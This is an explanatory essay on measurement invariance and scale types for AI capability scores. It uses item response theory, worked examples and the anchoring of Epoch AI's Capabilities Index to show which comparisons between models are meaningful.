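# Measurement invariance and which comparisons between AI capability scores are meaningful

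## What an ability score is and when a comparison is meaningful

An ability score is a number that a statistical model assigns to an AI system based on its answers to many test questions. The method comes from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, where examiners use it to compare people who took different tests. In AI, it is now an alternative to the plain percentage correct. Epoch AI, a research organisation, fits its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to results from many benchmarks at once, and other groups publish win-odds ratings like those of chess players. People use these scores to infer ratios, rates of progress and jumps between generations of models. Whether such inferences are meaningful depends on the kind of scale behind the score and on measurement invariance, the condition that models of equal ability have the same chance of success on each question whatever group they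 belong to.

Suppose an old model, Z, solves 20 questions on a 100-question test, its successor A solves 40, and a newer model B solves 60. Someone might claim that B is better than A, that B is twice as good as A, or that the gap between B and A equals the gap between A and Z.

### Why percentage correct does not settle the claims

Suppose models Z, A and B score 20, 40 and 60 on a 100-question test, and each model solves every question the previous one solves. B solves 1.5 times as many questions as A, but this doesn't mean B has 1.5 times the ability, because the ratio depends on which questions the test includes. If we remove the 20 questions that all three solve, the scores become 0, 20 and 40 out of 80, and B's score is twice A's. If we instead add 100 easy questions that all three solve, the scores become 120, 140 and 160 out of 200, and the ratio falls to 1.14, though the models haven't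 changed. The gaps between scores also depend on the questions. If we remove from the original test ten questions that A solves and Z fails, the gap between Z and A shrinks to ten questions, while the gap between A and B stays at 20. Only the order of the models stays the same across all these changes.

The shortened test also has a floor. Z scores zero on it, as would a far weaker model, even though Z can still answer the 20 questions that the author removed. The test has a ceiling too, because a model that already solves nearly every question can't score much higher even if it improves. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, argues that any benchmark whose difficulty is calibrated on humans or on current AI systems either becomes circular or soon saturates.

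The percentage also rests on assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who treats a score as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. The ordinary average corresponds to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century account in which an observed score is a true score plus random error. In practice, this approach treats all questions as equally informative. Item response theory, the source of most ability scores, does not make that assumption.

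### From answers to an ability score

Both theories start from the same table, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) call the response matrix in *AI Measurement Science*. It has one row for each system, one column for each item, and the result in each cell. An item is one scored unit of the test, which may be a question, a programming task or, in an index such as the ECI, a whole benchmark. In tests of AI agents, a row typically represents a model together with its scaffold, the software that governs its search strategy, tool use and error recovery. Part of the resulting "ability" is therefore due to the scaffold.

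Item response theory treats the table as the product of a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and that the analyst infers from the responses. Ability is the latent variable here. Each item has a response curve, which gives the probability of success on that item as a function of ability. In the widely used two-parameter model the curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ (theta) stands for the AI model's ability, b for the item's difficulty and a for its discrimination. Difficulty is the point on the ability scale where the chance of success is one half. Discrimination is how steeply that chance rises with ability at that point. The link function is the assumed curve that turns ability minus difficulty into a probability, in this case the S-shaped logistic function. If all the items have the same discrimination, the two-parameter model reduces to the Rasch model,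 which matters later for the question of equal units.

Suppose A has an ability of 0 and B an ability of 1, and both attempt an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. For B, a(θ − b) is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, so the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. For A, a(θ − b) is −1, which gives 27%. On a harder item, with difficulty 2.5 and the same discrimination, B succeeds 4.7% of the time and A 0.7%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 46 percentage points on the first item and 4 on the second, while B's success rate is 2.7 times A's on the first and 7.1 times A's on the second.

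B's log-odds of success exceed A's by the same amount, exactly 2, on both items. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), and under this model they equal a(θ − b).

To estimate abilities, the analyst finds the values of θ, a and b that make the observed table most probable. As Jo and Wilson note, two models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. For example, a test might have two items of difficulty 0, the first with a discrimination of 2 and the second with a discrimination of 0.5. The most probable ability is about 0.86 for a model that solves only the first item and about −0.86 for a model that solves only the second, although both score 50%.

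*Conclusion*, the last chapter of Stanford University's online textbook on AI measurement, reports that Rasch and two-parameter models fit AI benchmark data well, although psychometricians developed them to measure people. This good fit is a reason to take the curves seriously as predictions, but a weaker reason to believe that equal differences in θ are equal amounts of ability, because measurement theorists still dispute whether abilities are quantities of that kind.

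### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, without reaching agreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in which changes to the numbers leave the scale fit for its purpose. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call such a change an admissible transformation. A transformation of an ability score is admissible if, with matching changes to the item parameters, it leaves every prediction of the model unchanged.

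On an ordinal scale, any strictly increasing function is admissible, because only the order of the values carries information. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale, we can multiply by a positive constant and add a constant, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, because the unit and the zero are both conventions. On a ratio scale, we can only multiply by a positive constant, because the zero is fixed.

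*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) applies the same classification to AI, and the last column of the table follows its assignments.

| Scale | Admissible transformations | What survives them | Familiar example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | order | hardness of minerals | rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | x′ = kx + c, with k > 0 | order, ratios of gaps | temperature in Celsius | capability score from an item response model |
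| Ratio | x′ = kx, with k > 0 | order, ratios of gaps, ratios of values | temperature in kelvin | training time, energy use, parameter count |

Temperature illustrates the differences. If one day is 10 °C and the next is 20 °C, the Celsius number doubles, but the same temperatures in kelvin are 283.15 and 293.15, a ratio of about 1.04. Whether the second day was "twice as hot" therefore depends on the scale. If a third day is 30 °C, the gaps between successive days are equal in Celsius, kelvin and Fahrenheit. Ratios of kelvin values describe something real, unlike ratios of Celsius values, because the kelvin scale starts at the physical zero of temperature.

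Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical claim as meaningful if and only if its truth value is the same under every admissible transformation of the scale. A meaningful claim, such as "A is better than B", can be false. They also concede that the condition may be necessary but not sufficient, since a particular science can require further invariances, as classical mechanics does for observers in uniform motion.

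Suppose an item response model gives Z, A and B abilities of 1, 2 and 4 on some test. B's ability is twice A's, and the gap between A and B is twice the gap between Z and A. If ability is on an interval scale, we can replace each ability θ with 10θ + 100, which gives the equally valid values 110, 120 and 140. B's value is now about 1.17 times A's, but the second gap is still twice the first. If the scale is only ordinal, we can also take the base-2 logarithm of the original abilities, which gives 0, 1 and 2 and makes the two gaps equal. B leads in every version. "Better" is meaningful on every scale type in the table, comparing gaps requires at least an interval scale, and "twice as good" requires a ratio scale.

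A published index has a fixed zero and a fixed unit, so a claim about the ratio of two published values is true or false, but only relative to that choice of scale. Suppes and Zinnes make this point about temperature. Once a speaker names the Fahrenheit scale, a claim about the ratio of two temperatures is true or false, but it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. The same is true of ratios of ECI values, since Epoch sets the zero and the unit by convention. Such conventions are normal. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that many scales rest on consensus, with familiar reference points such as the freezing and boiling of water. In testing, such a reference point is called an anchor: a model, an item or a population whose value the makers of the scale fix by convention or assume to be stable.

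The test applies to whole claims, because a rule that permits or forbids particular operations is too crude. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to say that two days' temperatures add up to more than a third day's, but meaningful to say that January was warmer on average than February, although both claims involve addition. If an ability scale is only ordinal, a comparison of averages can depend on which order-preserving version of the scale is used. For example, if one company has models with abilities of 1 and 9 and another has models with abilities of 4 and 5, the first company has the higher average, 5 to 4.5. Taking square roots preserves the order of all four models, but gives the second company the higher average, 2.12 to 2.

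Much depends on an ability score's scale type, and the early literature was cautious about assigning one. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales. A version of his 1959 classification in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists raw scores as ordinal and standard scores as interval, with a question mark. Perrier is similarly cautious. He lists a capability score under interval scales but calls it hypothetical, and he regards finding the right scale type for each attribute of an AI system as a major theoretical challenge. Stanford University's *Models*, a chapter of the same online textbook, argues that ability can be measured on an interval scale at most, because nobody can lay the abilities of two models end to end as one lays rods. Hernández-Orallo disagrees and claims that his own test has a ratio scale, in bits.

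A number's appearance doesn't reliably show what type of scale it is on. In the Stanford chapter's example, an accuracy of 0.86 is on a ratio scale as a count of correct answers. As a measure of ability, it is on an interval scale at best, and only on an ordinal scale without a fitted model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with a stated probability such as 50%. Because time horizons are given in minutes and hours, readers can also mistake a ratio of durations for a ratio of abilities.

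Even comparisons in the ordinal row require that systems can be ordered on a single line from less to more capable. Perrier warns that such a line might not exist, because one system may excel at some tasks and lag at others. If A leads in mathematics and B in programming, which one ranks higher depends on the mix of items.

### Precision and validity are separate questions

A claim can be meaningful and still lack support. Suppose one model answers 430 of 500 questions correctly and another answers 420. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool, the first model's true success rate on the pool has a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 89%, which includes the second model's observed rate of 84%. The claim that the first model is better at questions from this pool is meaningful, but these totals do not establish it. A question-by-question comparison might. More data would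 also help, but it could not support a claim that one model has twice the ability of another on an interval scale, because that ratio depends on the choice of zero.

Stevens treated a scale's type as separate from its precision, bias and usefulness, which can differ greatly between scales of the same type. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) likewise lists the interpretability of score differences separately from construct validity, the relation between a benchmark's tasks and the real-world harms they stand in for.

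A score is valid if it measures what its users intend it to measure. Stanford University's *Validity*, another chapter of the textbook, puts this question before the statistical ones, because estimating benchmark performance more precisely doesn't help if that performance doesn't reflect the property of interest. Its example is a coding benchmark with items copied from a popular programming-tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, and the benchmark passes every internal check. But the top models are exactly those trained on the tutorial site, and the benchmark measures how well they have memorised its solutions.

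## Finding the transformations that leave predictions unchanged

Even a valid score has a scale that its makers partly chose. How much they chose depends on the response model, and we can work it out with a few lines of algebra.

### The two-parameter model

In the two-parameter model, ability θ, difficulty b and discrimination a affect the probability of success only through the product a(θ − b). Any change to these numbers that preserves the product also preserves the probability. One such change multiplies every ability by a constant k and adds a constant c, does the same to every difficulty, and divides every discrimination by k:

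θ′ = kθ + c,  b′ = kb + c,  a′ = a/k

Both constants then cancel:

a′(θ′ − b′) = (a/k)(kθ + c − kb − c) = a(θ − b)

In the earlier example, models A and B have abilities of 0 and 1, and the item has difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 2. B solves it 73% of the time and A 27%. With k = 10 and c = 100, the abilities become 100 and 110, the difficulty 105 and the discrimination 0.2. B's log-odds of success are 0.2 × (110 − 105) = 1, as before, so its success rate is still 73%. More data would not help anyone choose between the two sets of parameters, because both give the same probability for every possible result.

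No other change of scale has this property as long as every item keeps a logistic curve. To see why, suppose that two sets of parameters give every model the same probability on every item. The logistic function never takes the same value twice, so the log-odds must agree as well, which means that a′(θ′ − b′) = a(θ − b). For any item with a discrimination other than zero, we can solve for the new ability:

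θ′ = (a/a′)θ + (b′ − (a/a′)b)

The item's parameters are constants, so a plot of the new abilities against the old ones is a straight line with slope k = a/a′ and intercept c = b′ − kb. Every other such item also gives a straight line. If at least two models differ in ability, all these lines pass through the same two points, so they are the same line, and k and c are the same for the whole test.

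Mathematicians call such a transformation affine. The admissible transformations of an interval scale are exactly the affine transformations with positive k, but nothing so far rules out a negative k. With k = −1 and c = 0, A's ability stays at 0, B's becomes −1, and the item has difficulty −0.5 and discrimination −2. B's log-odds are −2 × (−1 + 0.5) = 1, so B still succeeds 73% of the time, but the better model has the lower score.

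If k could have either sign, "B is better than A" would not be meaningful, though a claim about the ratio of two gaps would be, since both gaps change sign together. Analysts therefore assume that discriminations are positive, so that more ability means more success. This settles which end of the scale is the top. The data can still show that strong models do worse than weak ones on a particular item, because changing the sign of k flips the sign of every discrimination and leaves that item's sign opposite to the others'.

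The result also depends on keeping the logistic curve. Choi (2026) points out in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that any strictly increasing transformation of ability leaves the probabilities unchanged if the items' curves may change shape to match, and the scale is then only ordinal. Whether equal gaps mean equal gains therefore depends on how well justified the logistic shape is.

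### One discrimination for every item

Analysts who use the Rasch model often set its shared discrimination to 1, so the log-odds are θ − b. Multiplying abilities and difficulties by k then changes the log-odds to k(θ − b), because the discrimination can no longer be divided by k to compensate. This equals θ − b for every model and item only if k = 1 or every model's ability equals every item's difficulty. Otherwise, predictions stay unchanged only when the same constant c is added to all abilities and difficulties.

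If A has ability 0, B has ability 1 and the item has difficulty 0.5, this model predicts a success rate of 38% for A and 62% for B. Adding 100 to all three numbers leaves these predictions unchanged. Multiplying the original numbers by 10 puts B's ability at 10 and the item's difficulty at 5, which raises B's predicted success rate to 99.3%.

When only shifts are admissible, the size of a single gap is meaningful, not just the ratio of two gaps. A gap of 1 means that B's odds of success are e (about 2.72) times A's on every item in the test. But this unit depends on the decision to set the slope to 1. A common slope of 0.1 would make abilities and difficulties ten times as large and leave the predictions unchanged.

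### Several abilities at once

When a model has several latent variables, a much wider range of transformations leaves its predictions unchanged. If a test draws on two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the log-odds of success on an item are a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two abilities and d is a threshold. For any number of abilities, we can write this as a·θ − d, where a is the list of discriminations and θ is the list of abilities.

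Now let M be any invertible matrix. It replaces each ability with a weighted sum of the old abilities, in such a way that the old ones can still be recovered. The transformation

θ′ = Mθ + c,  a′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀa,  d′ = d + a′·c

leaves every probability unchanged, because a′·θ′ − d′ = a·M⁻¹Mθ + a′·c − d − a′·c = a·θ − d. With one ability, the analyst has two free numbers to fix by convention, k and c. With two abilities there are six, four in the matrix and two in the shift, and with four abilities there are twenty.

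Some of these transformations rotate the axes and can change which model scores highest on a factor. In the table below, item X depends only on the first ability and has a threshold of 2.5, while item Y depends only on the second and has a threshold of 1.

| | Original axes | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of A | (3, 0) | (2.12, −2.12) |
| Abilities of B | (2, 2) | (2.83, 0) |
| Discriminations of item X | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
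| Discriminations of item Y | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Success on X | A 62%, B 38% | A 62%, B 38% |
| Success on Y | A 27%, B 73% | A 27%, B 73% |

A leads on the first factor before the rotation and B leads on it afterwards, though no prediction has changed. "A leads on factor 1" is therefore meaningless until someone says how the axes were chosen. We can still meaningfully say that A is stronger than B in the mix of abilities that item X draws on, because rotating the axes doesn't change that mix.

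Factor analysis software chooses axes by a rule, but other choices are possible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) mentions Greg Burnham's principal components analysis of AI benchmark results, in which two components explained most of the variation. One was roughly general capability. Burnham named the other "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Principal components analysis puts its first axis in the direction of greatest variation and the next at right angles to it. If we rotated both axes within the same plane, they would reproduce the benchmark scores equally well, but they would need new names and might rank the models differently.

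Other matrices stretch one axis without changing the others. This can change whether a model appears better at mathematics than at programming, because the two axes have unrelated units. Epoch AI, which publishes separate indices for domains such as mathematics and software engineering, relates the units by convention. A mathematics score of 160 means the performance on mathematics benchmarks that one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. "Better at mathematics than at programming" then means better relative to the profile of a typical model.

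### The equation and fit behind the ECI

The ECI applies the two-parameter model to whole benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, write the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic function, C_m the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. These are θ, b and a under other names, except that the left-hand side is an average score over the benchmark's questions, where item response theory would have the chance of passing a single question.

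A benchmark's slope depends on how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. The slopes are small numbers only because an ECI point is a small unit. On an index with units ten times as large, they would be 0.8 and 2.1.

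In 2025, Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks so that the remaining models would have enough benchmarks in common.

Overlap matters because a fit uses only the filled cells, whereas the proof above compared predictions for every model on every item. If half the models had been scored on half the benchmarks and the other models on the remaining benchmarks, each half could have its own k and c, and no comparison between the halves would be meaningful. A single shared benchmark would in principle join them, because its slope would force both halves to have the same k and its difficulty would force them to have the same c. If the halves shared models instead, they would need two of different ability, because one model supplies only one equation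 for two unknowns.

Ho and colleagues list the same two indeterminacies that the algebra gives. The first, which they call a multiplicative rescale, multiplies the slopes by k and divides the capabilities and difficulties by k. They allow any k except zero, so a negative k can reverse the direction of the scale. The second, an additive shift, adds the same number to every capability and difficulty. To remove both, they chose WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, as an anchor benchmark and gave it a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0. The slope fixes the unit and direction of the scale, and the difficulty fixes its zero. Fixing these two values reduces the 255 parameters (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) to the 253 free parameters that they report.

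The public index now uses a Bayesian fit, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter, whereas least squares gives a single best value. Epoch AI fixes the index's raw scale with three constraints that don't single out a benchmark. The difficulties must sum to zero, which rules out shifts because adding a nonzero c to all of them would change the sum. The slopes must multiply to 1, which rules out changes of unit because dividing all of them by a positive k other than 1 would change the product. Every slope must be positive, which fixes the direction of the scale. This last constraint is stronger than fixing only the sign of WinoGrande's slope, because it excludes in advance any benchmark on which better models do worse.

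After the fit, Epoch converts the raw scale to the published one with an affine transformation that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Claude) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Claude)

### What a penalty adds

Equivalent solutions fit the data equally well, so a criterion based only on fit can't distinguish between them. But Ho and colleagues also used L2 regularisation with a strength of 0.1, which adds a penalty to the misfit. This penalty grows with the squares of the parameters and can differ between equivalent solutions.

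The smallest example has one model with a capability of 2 and one benchmark with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. The log-odds are 1, and the squares of the three parameters add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If we subtract 1.5 from both the capability and the difficulty, they become 0.5 and −0.5. The log-odds are still 1, but the sum of squares falls to 1.5. If we then multiply the capability and difficulty by 1.19 and divide the slope by 1.19, the sum falls to its minimum of about 1.41. A penalty on the squares of all the parameters helps select one zero and one unit from infinitely many solutions with the same predictions. It can't select the direction of the scale, because reversing the sign of every parameter doesn't change the squares.

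That selection reflects only a preference for small numbers, which has statistical advantages when data are sparse, and not anything about the models. Without a penalty, switching the anchor from WinoGrande to another benchmark would only relabel the scores, but with a penalty, it can also shift the estimates relative to one another. This is because a new anchor can put the capabilities on a larger or smaller scale, which changes how much their squares count relative to the misfit. When Ho and colleagues tried other anchor benchmarks, the estimates usually changed very little.

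### GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on three scales

On the WinoGrande scale, Ho and colleagues estimate capabilities of 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. For illustration, we can convert these estimates to a scale like that of the public index by mapping 1.81 to 130 and 2.65 to 150. The conversion multiplies each estimate by k = 20/0.84, or about 23.8, and adds c = 130 − 23.8 × 1.81, or about 86.9. GPT-4's score becomes 23.8 × 1.60 + 86.9, or about 125.

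A third option, the usual one in psychometrics, is to set the population mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. If these three models are the whole population, the mean before rescaling is 2.02 and the standard deviation is 0.454.

| Anchor | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GPT-5 ÷ GPT-4 | Ratio of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One benchmark (WinoGrande) | 1.60 | 1.81 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 4 |
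| Two models (130 and 150) | 125 | 130 | 150 | 1.20 | 4 |
| Population (mean 0, spread 1) | −0.93 | −0.46 | 1.39 | −1.5 | 4 |

All three rows predict the same score for every model on every benchmark. Someone who divides GPT-5's value by GPT-4's could conclude that GPT-5 is 66% more capable, 20% more capable, or −1.5 times as capable, depending on the row. But the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is four times the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row.

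Ho and colleagues concede that a capability of about 2.6 isn't informative by itself. They suggest measuring scores in units of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In those units, o1-mini at its high setting, with a capability of 2.16, is about half a jump above GPT-4. This is a ratio of gaps, so it is the same on all three scales. Epoch AI also says that neither an absolute ECI value nor a trend's slope in points per year is meaningful by itself, although a change in the slope indicates faster or slower progress.

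Formulas that take capability as an input must change when the scale does. Ho and colleagues relate capability to time horizon with the equation horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), which implies that the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability. On the illustrative scale, that doubling takes 4.5 points. When Epoch launched the index, its rule of thumb was one doubling about every 5 points.

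### What each anchor makes easy to read

An anchor benchmark ties capability scores to a particular test. With WinoGrande at difficulty 0 and slope 1, a model's capability is the log-odds of its expected WinoGrande score, so 1.60 corresponds to 83% and 2.65 to 93%. But benchmarks become less able to separate models as models improve. WinoGrande barely separates recent models, so the estimates of its slope and difficulty rest mostly on results from older, weaker ones. Any error in those two estimates carries over into the zero and unit of the whole scale.

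With a population anchor, the reader can see how a model compares with its peers. A score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average. Choi objects that such a score only compares the test-taker with the other people in the sample and doesn't show what the test-taker can do. The problem is worse for AI models than in schools, because the population of models changes every month. If we add Claude 2.0, with a capability of 1.40, to the three models in the table, GPT-5's score rises from 1.39 to 1.65 standard deviations, even though GPT-5 hasn't changed. An analyst can prevent this by freezing the reference population, but after a few years few readers will remember what level of capability was average in it.

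Anchoring on two models makes differences between models easy to interpret, at least for people who have used both. Twenty ECI points are the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and ten points are half that gap. Setting one model above the other also fixes the direction of the scale, so we need no separate assumption about signs. But readers can't learn what either model can do from the values 130 and 150. For that, they have to go back to the response curves of individual benchmarks, as in the WeirdML and ARC-AGI example.

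The two anchor models' scores also have no uncertainty, by construction. Epoch's Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of parameters, and Epoch AI rescales each set separately so that the anchors always score 130 and 150. Any uncertainty about the anchors moves into the intervals of the other models, which describe their positions relative to the anchors. An error in the distance between the anchors matters more for models further from them. In a September 2026 edition of the index, Grok 4, which lies between the anchors at 146.91, has a 90% interval about 3 points wide. The interval is 9 points wide for GPT-4, at 126.19, and 39 points wide for a small 2023 model at 54.33. Sparse data on old models probably account for part of the difference.

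Some psychometricians prefer to anchor a scale to a defined domain of tasks, with 0 for the level at which nobody would succeed on any of them and 1 for the level at which everyone would succeed on all of them. Choi develops a family of such scales, intended to have a non-arbitrary zero. But the scores can vary widely with the estimation method. In Choi's reanalysis of Law School Admission Test results, examinees with perfect scores came out at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery.

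### Why scores move when the index is refitted

A model's ECI can change even if nobody tests the model again. Epoch AI attributes this to estimating all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. If a model scores 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, its capability is 1 unit above the benchmark's difficulty. If new results from other models raise the estimated difficulty by 0.3, the same score implies a capability 0.3 higher. If the new results instead lower the slope to 0.8, the score implies a capability 1.25 units above the difficulty. In practice a model has scores on several benchmarks, and its estimated capability is a compromise between the values they imply.

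For example, Ho and colleagues' main analysis uses data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 older results, GPT-5's estimated capability fell from 2.65 to 2.61 and GPT-4's rose from 1.60 to 1.62, so the gap between them shrank by about 6%.

This kind of movement can be distinguished algebraically from a change of anchor. An affine transformation that leaves both 130 and 150 unchanged must leave every other number unchanged too. So if the same two anchor models keep their values from one edition to the next and a third model's score changes, the third model's estimated position has changed, and relabelling can't explain the difference.

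A change of anchor can be easy to miss when it involves only a small detail, such as how much reasoning GPT-5 was allowed. In an early edition, which drew on 1,123 evaluations of 147 models, Epoch AI set GPT-5 at its medium setting to 150, which put the high setting at 149.63 and Grok 4 at 145.90. The edition in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* has GPT-5 at its high setting at 150 and Grok 4 at 147.42. Re-anchoring the early edition on the high setting would have raised Grok 4 only to 146.20, so most of its 1.5-point rise came from new estimates.

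Changing the anchors doesn't change the ratio of two gaps, so "four times the gap" is a meaningful claim about these models, but the ratio does change with new estimates. GPT-4 scored 125.69 in the early edition and 126.19 in that of September 2026. With the anchors at 130 and 150, the gap above Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4.6 times the gap below it in the early edition and 5.2 times in the later one, compared with 4 in the paper's estimates. The data barely constrain this ratio. GPT-4's interval in the later edition runs from 120.78 to 130.06. At the lower end the ratio would be 2.2, and at the upper end GPT-4 would be level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so there would be no gap to divide by.

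The scores can change even when no information is added. Ho and colleagues point out that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight in the fit, although the questions and answers stayed the same. This happens because they fit their model to each benchmark's average score, so each benchmark counts once regardless of its size. A model fitted to individual questions would count each question once however they were grouped, but for many benchmarks nobody has published question-level results.

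## Judging whether equal gaps mean equal gains

Changing a scale's zero or unit doesn't change the ratio of two gaps, but this holds only while every benchmark keeps its logistic curve. Epoch AI makes a stronger claim about the ECI that also depends on that curve. It describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

In the logistic model, a 10-point rise on any one benchmark multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by its shortfall from 100%) by the same factor wherever the rise starts. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2.2 on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope. Equal rises can still change the percentage score by very different amounts. Going from 100 to 110 leaves the expected ARC-AGI score below 0.1%, while going from 140 to 150 takes it from 25% to 72%. Calling these two rises equal means choosing to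 measure gains in log-odds, and the dispute is over whether the data support that choice.

### Why the data alone give only an order

Take any strictly increasing function g and replace every ability θ with θ′ = g(θ). Then redraw each response curve so that its height at θ′ is the old height at θ:

P′(θ′) = P(g⁻¹(θ′))

The new curve undoes the transformation and then applies the old curve, so every model keeps the same chance of success on every item. Both scales therefore fit any set of results equally well. Only the order of the models must be the same on both.

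For example, suppose three models have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and every item has a discrimination of 1. If we replace each ability θ with θ′ = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with b′ = exp(b), the logistic curve becomes P = θ′/(θ′ + b′), a form that appears in Birnbaum (1968), *Some Latent Trait Models*. The abilities are now 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the two equal gaps become 1.72 and 4.67. On an item with a difficulty of 1 on the old scale and 2.72 on the new one, the strongest model succeeds 73% of the time on either scale.

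Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024), in *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, conclude that distances on a fitted model's ability scale have no inherent meaning. They cite an early source, Lord (1975), *The ‘ability’ scale in item characteristic curve theory*. In six sets of test data, Lord found that harder items tended to have higher discriminations. He called this an "unpleasant situation" and removed it by transforming the ability scale.

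For example, suppose three items have difficulties of 0, 1 and 2 and discriminations of 1, 2 and 4. We can stretch the ability scale so that a unit of old ability is twice as long at 1 as at 0, and twice as long again at 2. This flattens the items' curves so that all three are equally steep at their midpoints. But the gaps between the difficulties, which were equal, are now 1.44 and 2.89, and the curves are no longer exactly logistic. The test-takers' answers are equally likely under both scales, so the choice depends on whether the analyst prefers logistic curves, which the old scale gives, or discrimination that is unrelated to difficulty, which the new one gives.

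### The same three scores under different curves

Suppose three models score 50%, 73.1% and 88.1% on one benchmark. With a logistic curve and a slope of 1, their abilities are 0, 1 and 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so the two gaps in ability are equal.

Other link functions are just as defensible. The complementary log-log link is P = 1 − exp(−exp(x)), where x is a(θ − b). It suits tasks that a model solves if at least one of many independent attempts succeeds. The log-log link, P = exp(−exp(−x)), suits tasks that a model completes only if it makes no fatal error. On the complementary log-log curve, the three scores correspond to x = −0.37, 0.27 and 0.75, with gaps of 0.64 and 0.48. The table adds four other curves. Each curve has its own unit, so rows can be compared only in the last column.

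| Response curve | From 50% to 73.1% | From 73.1% to 88.1% | Second gap ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cumulative normal | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Logistic with a 25% guessing floor | 1.27 | 1.08 | 0.85 |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Straight line | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Every row fits the three scores perfectly and puts the models in the same order. The curve alone determines whether the second improvement was smaller than, equal to or larger than the first.

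Ho and colleagues note that scores on a benchmark of four-option questions start at about 25%, because random guesses are right a quarter of the time, and that errors in a benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%. A guessing floor or a lowered ceiling changes a benchmark's response curve.

Two curves that are almost impossible to tell apart can still imply different relative sizes for the same gaps. Birnbaum reports that the logistic and normal curves, after a suitable change of unit, always differ by less than one percentage point. But going from 99% to 99.9% is a slightly larger gain than going from 50% to 90% under the logistic curve, and only 60% as large under the normal curve. This happens because the two curves approach 100% at different rates, and near the ceiling a tiny difference in score corresponds to a large difference in ability. Claims about gaps are therefore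 safest when the models score near the middle of a benchmark's range.

### What more benchmarks can settle

With one benchmark, the choice of curve is a convention. Birnbaum argues that the analyst may give one item any increasing curve, because that choice only defines the ability scale. But once that scale is set, the data determine the curve of every other item, so the claim that all items share a shape could turn out to be false.

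Suppose the same three models score 11.9%, 26.9% and 50% on a second benchmark. If both benchmarks have the same kind of curve, differing only in difficulty and slope, the ratio of the two gaps must be the same on each. The logistic curve passes the test, with a ratio of 1 on both benchmarks. The complementary log-log curve fails because the ratio is 0.75 on the first benchmark and 0.88 on the second.

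The complementary log-log curves fail by very little, though. If we make them match the other five scores exactly, they predict 28.4% for the middle model on the second benchmark, where the real score is 26.9%. That error of 1.5 percentage points is about equal to the standard error of a score on a 1,000-question benchmark. Curves that differ this little in fit can give gap ratios that differ by 25%. Straight lines miss the same score by 8 percentage points.

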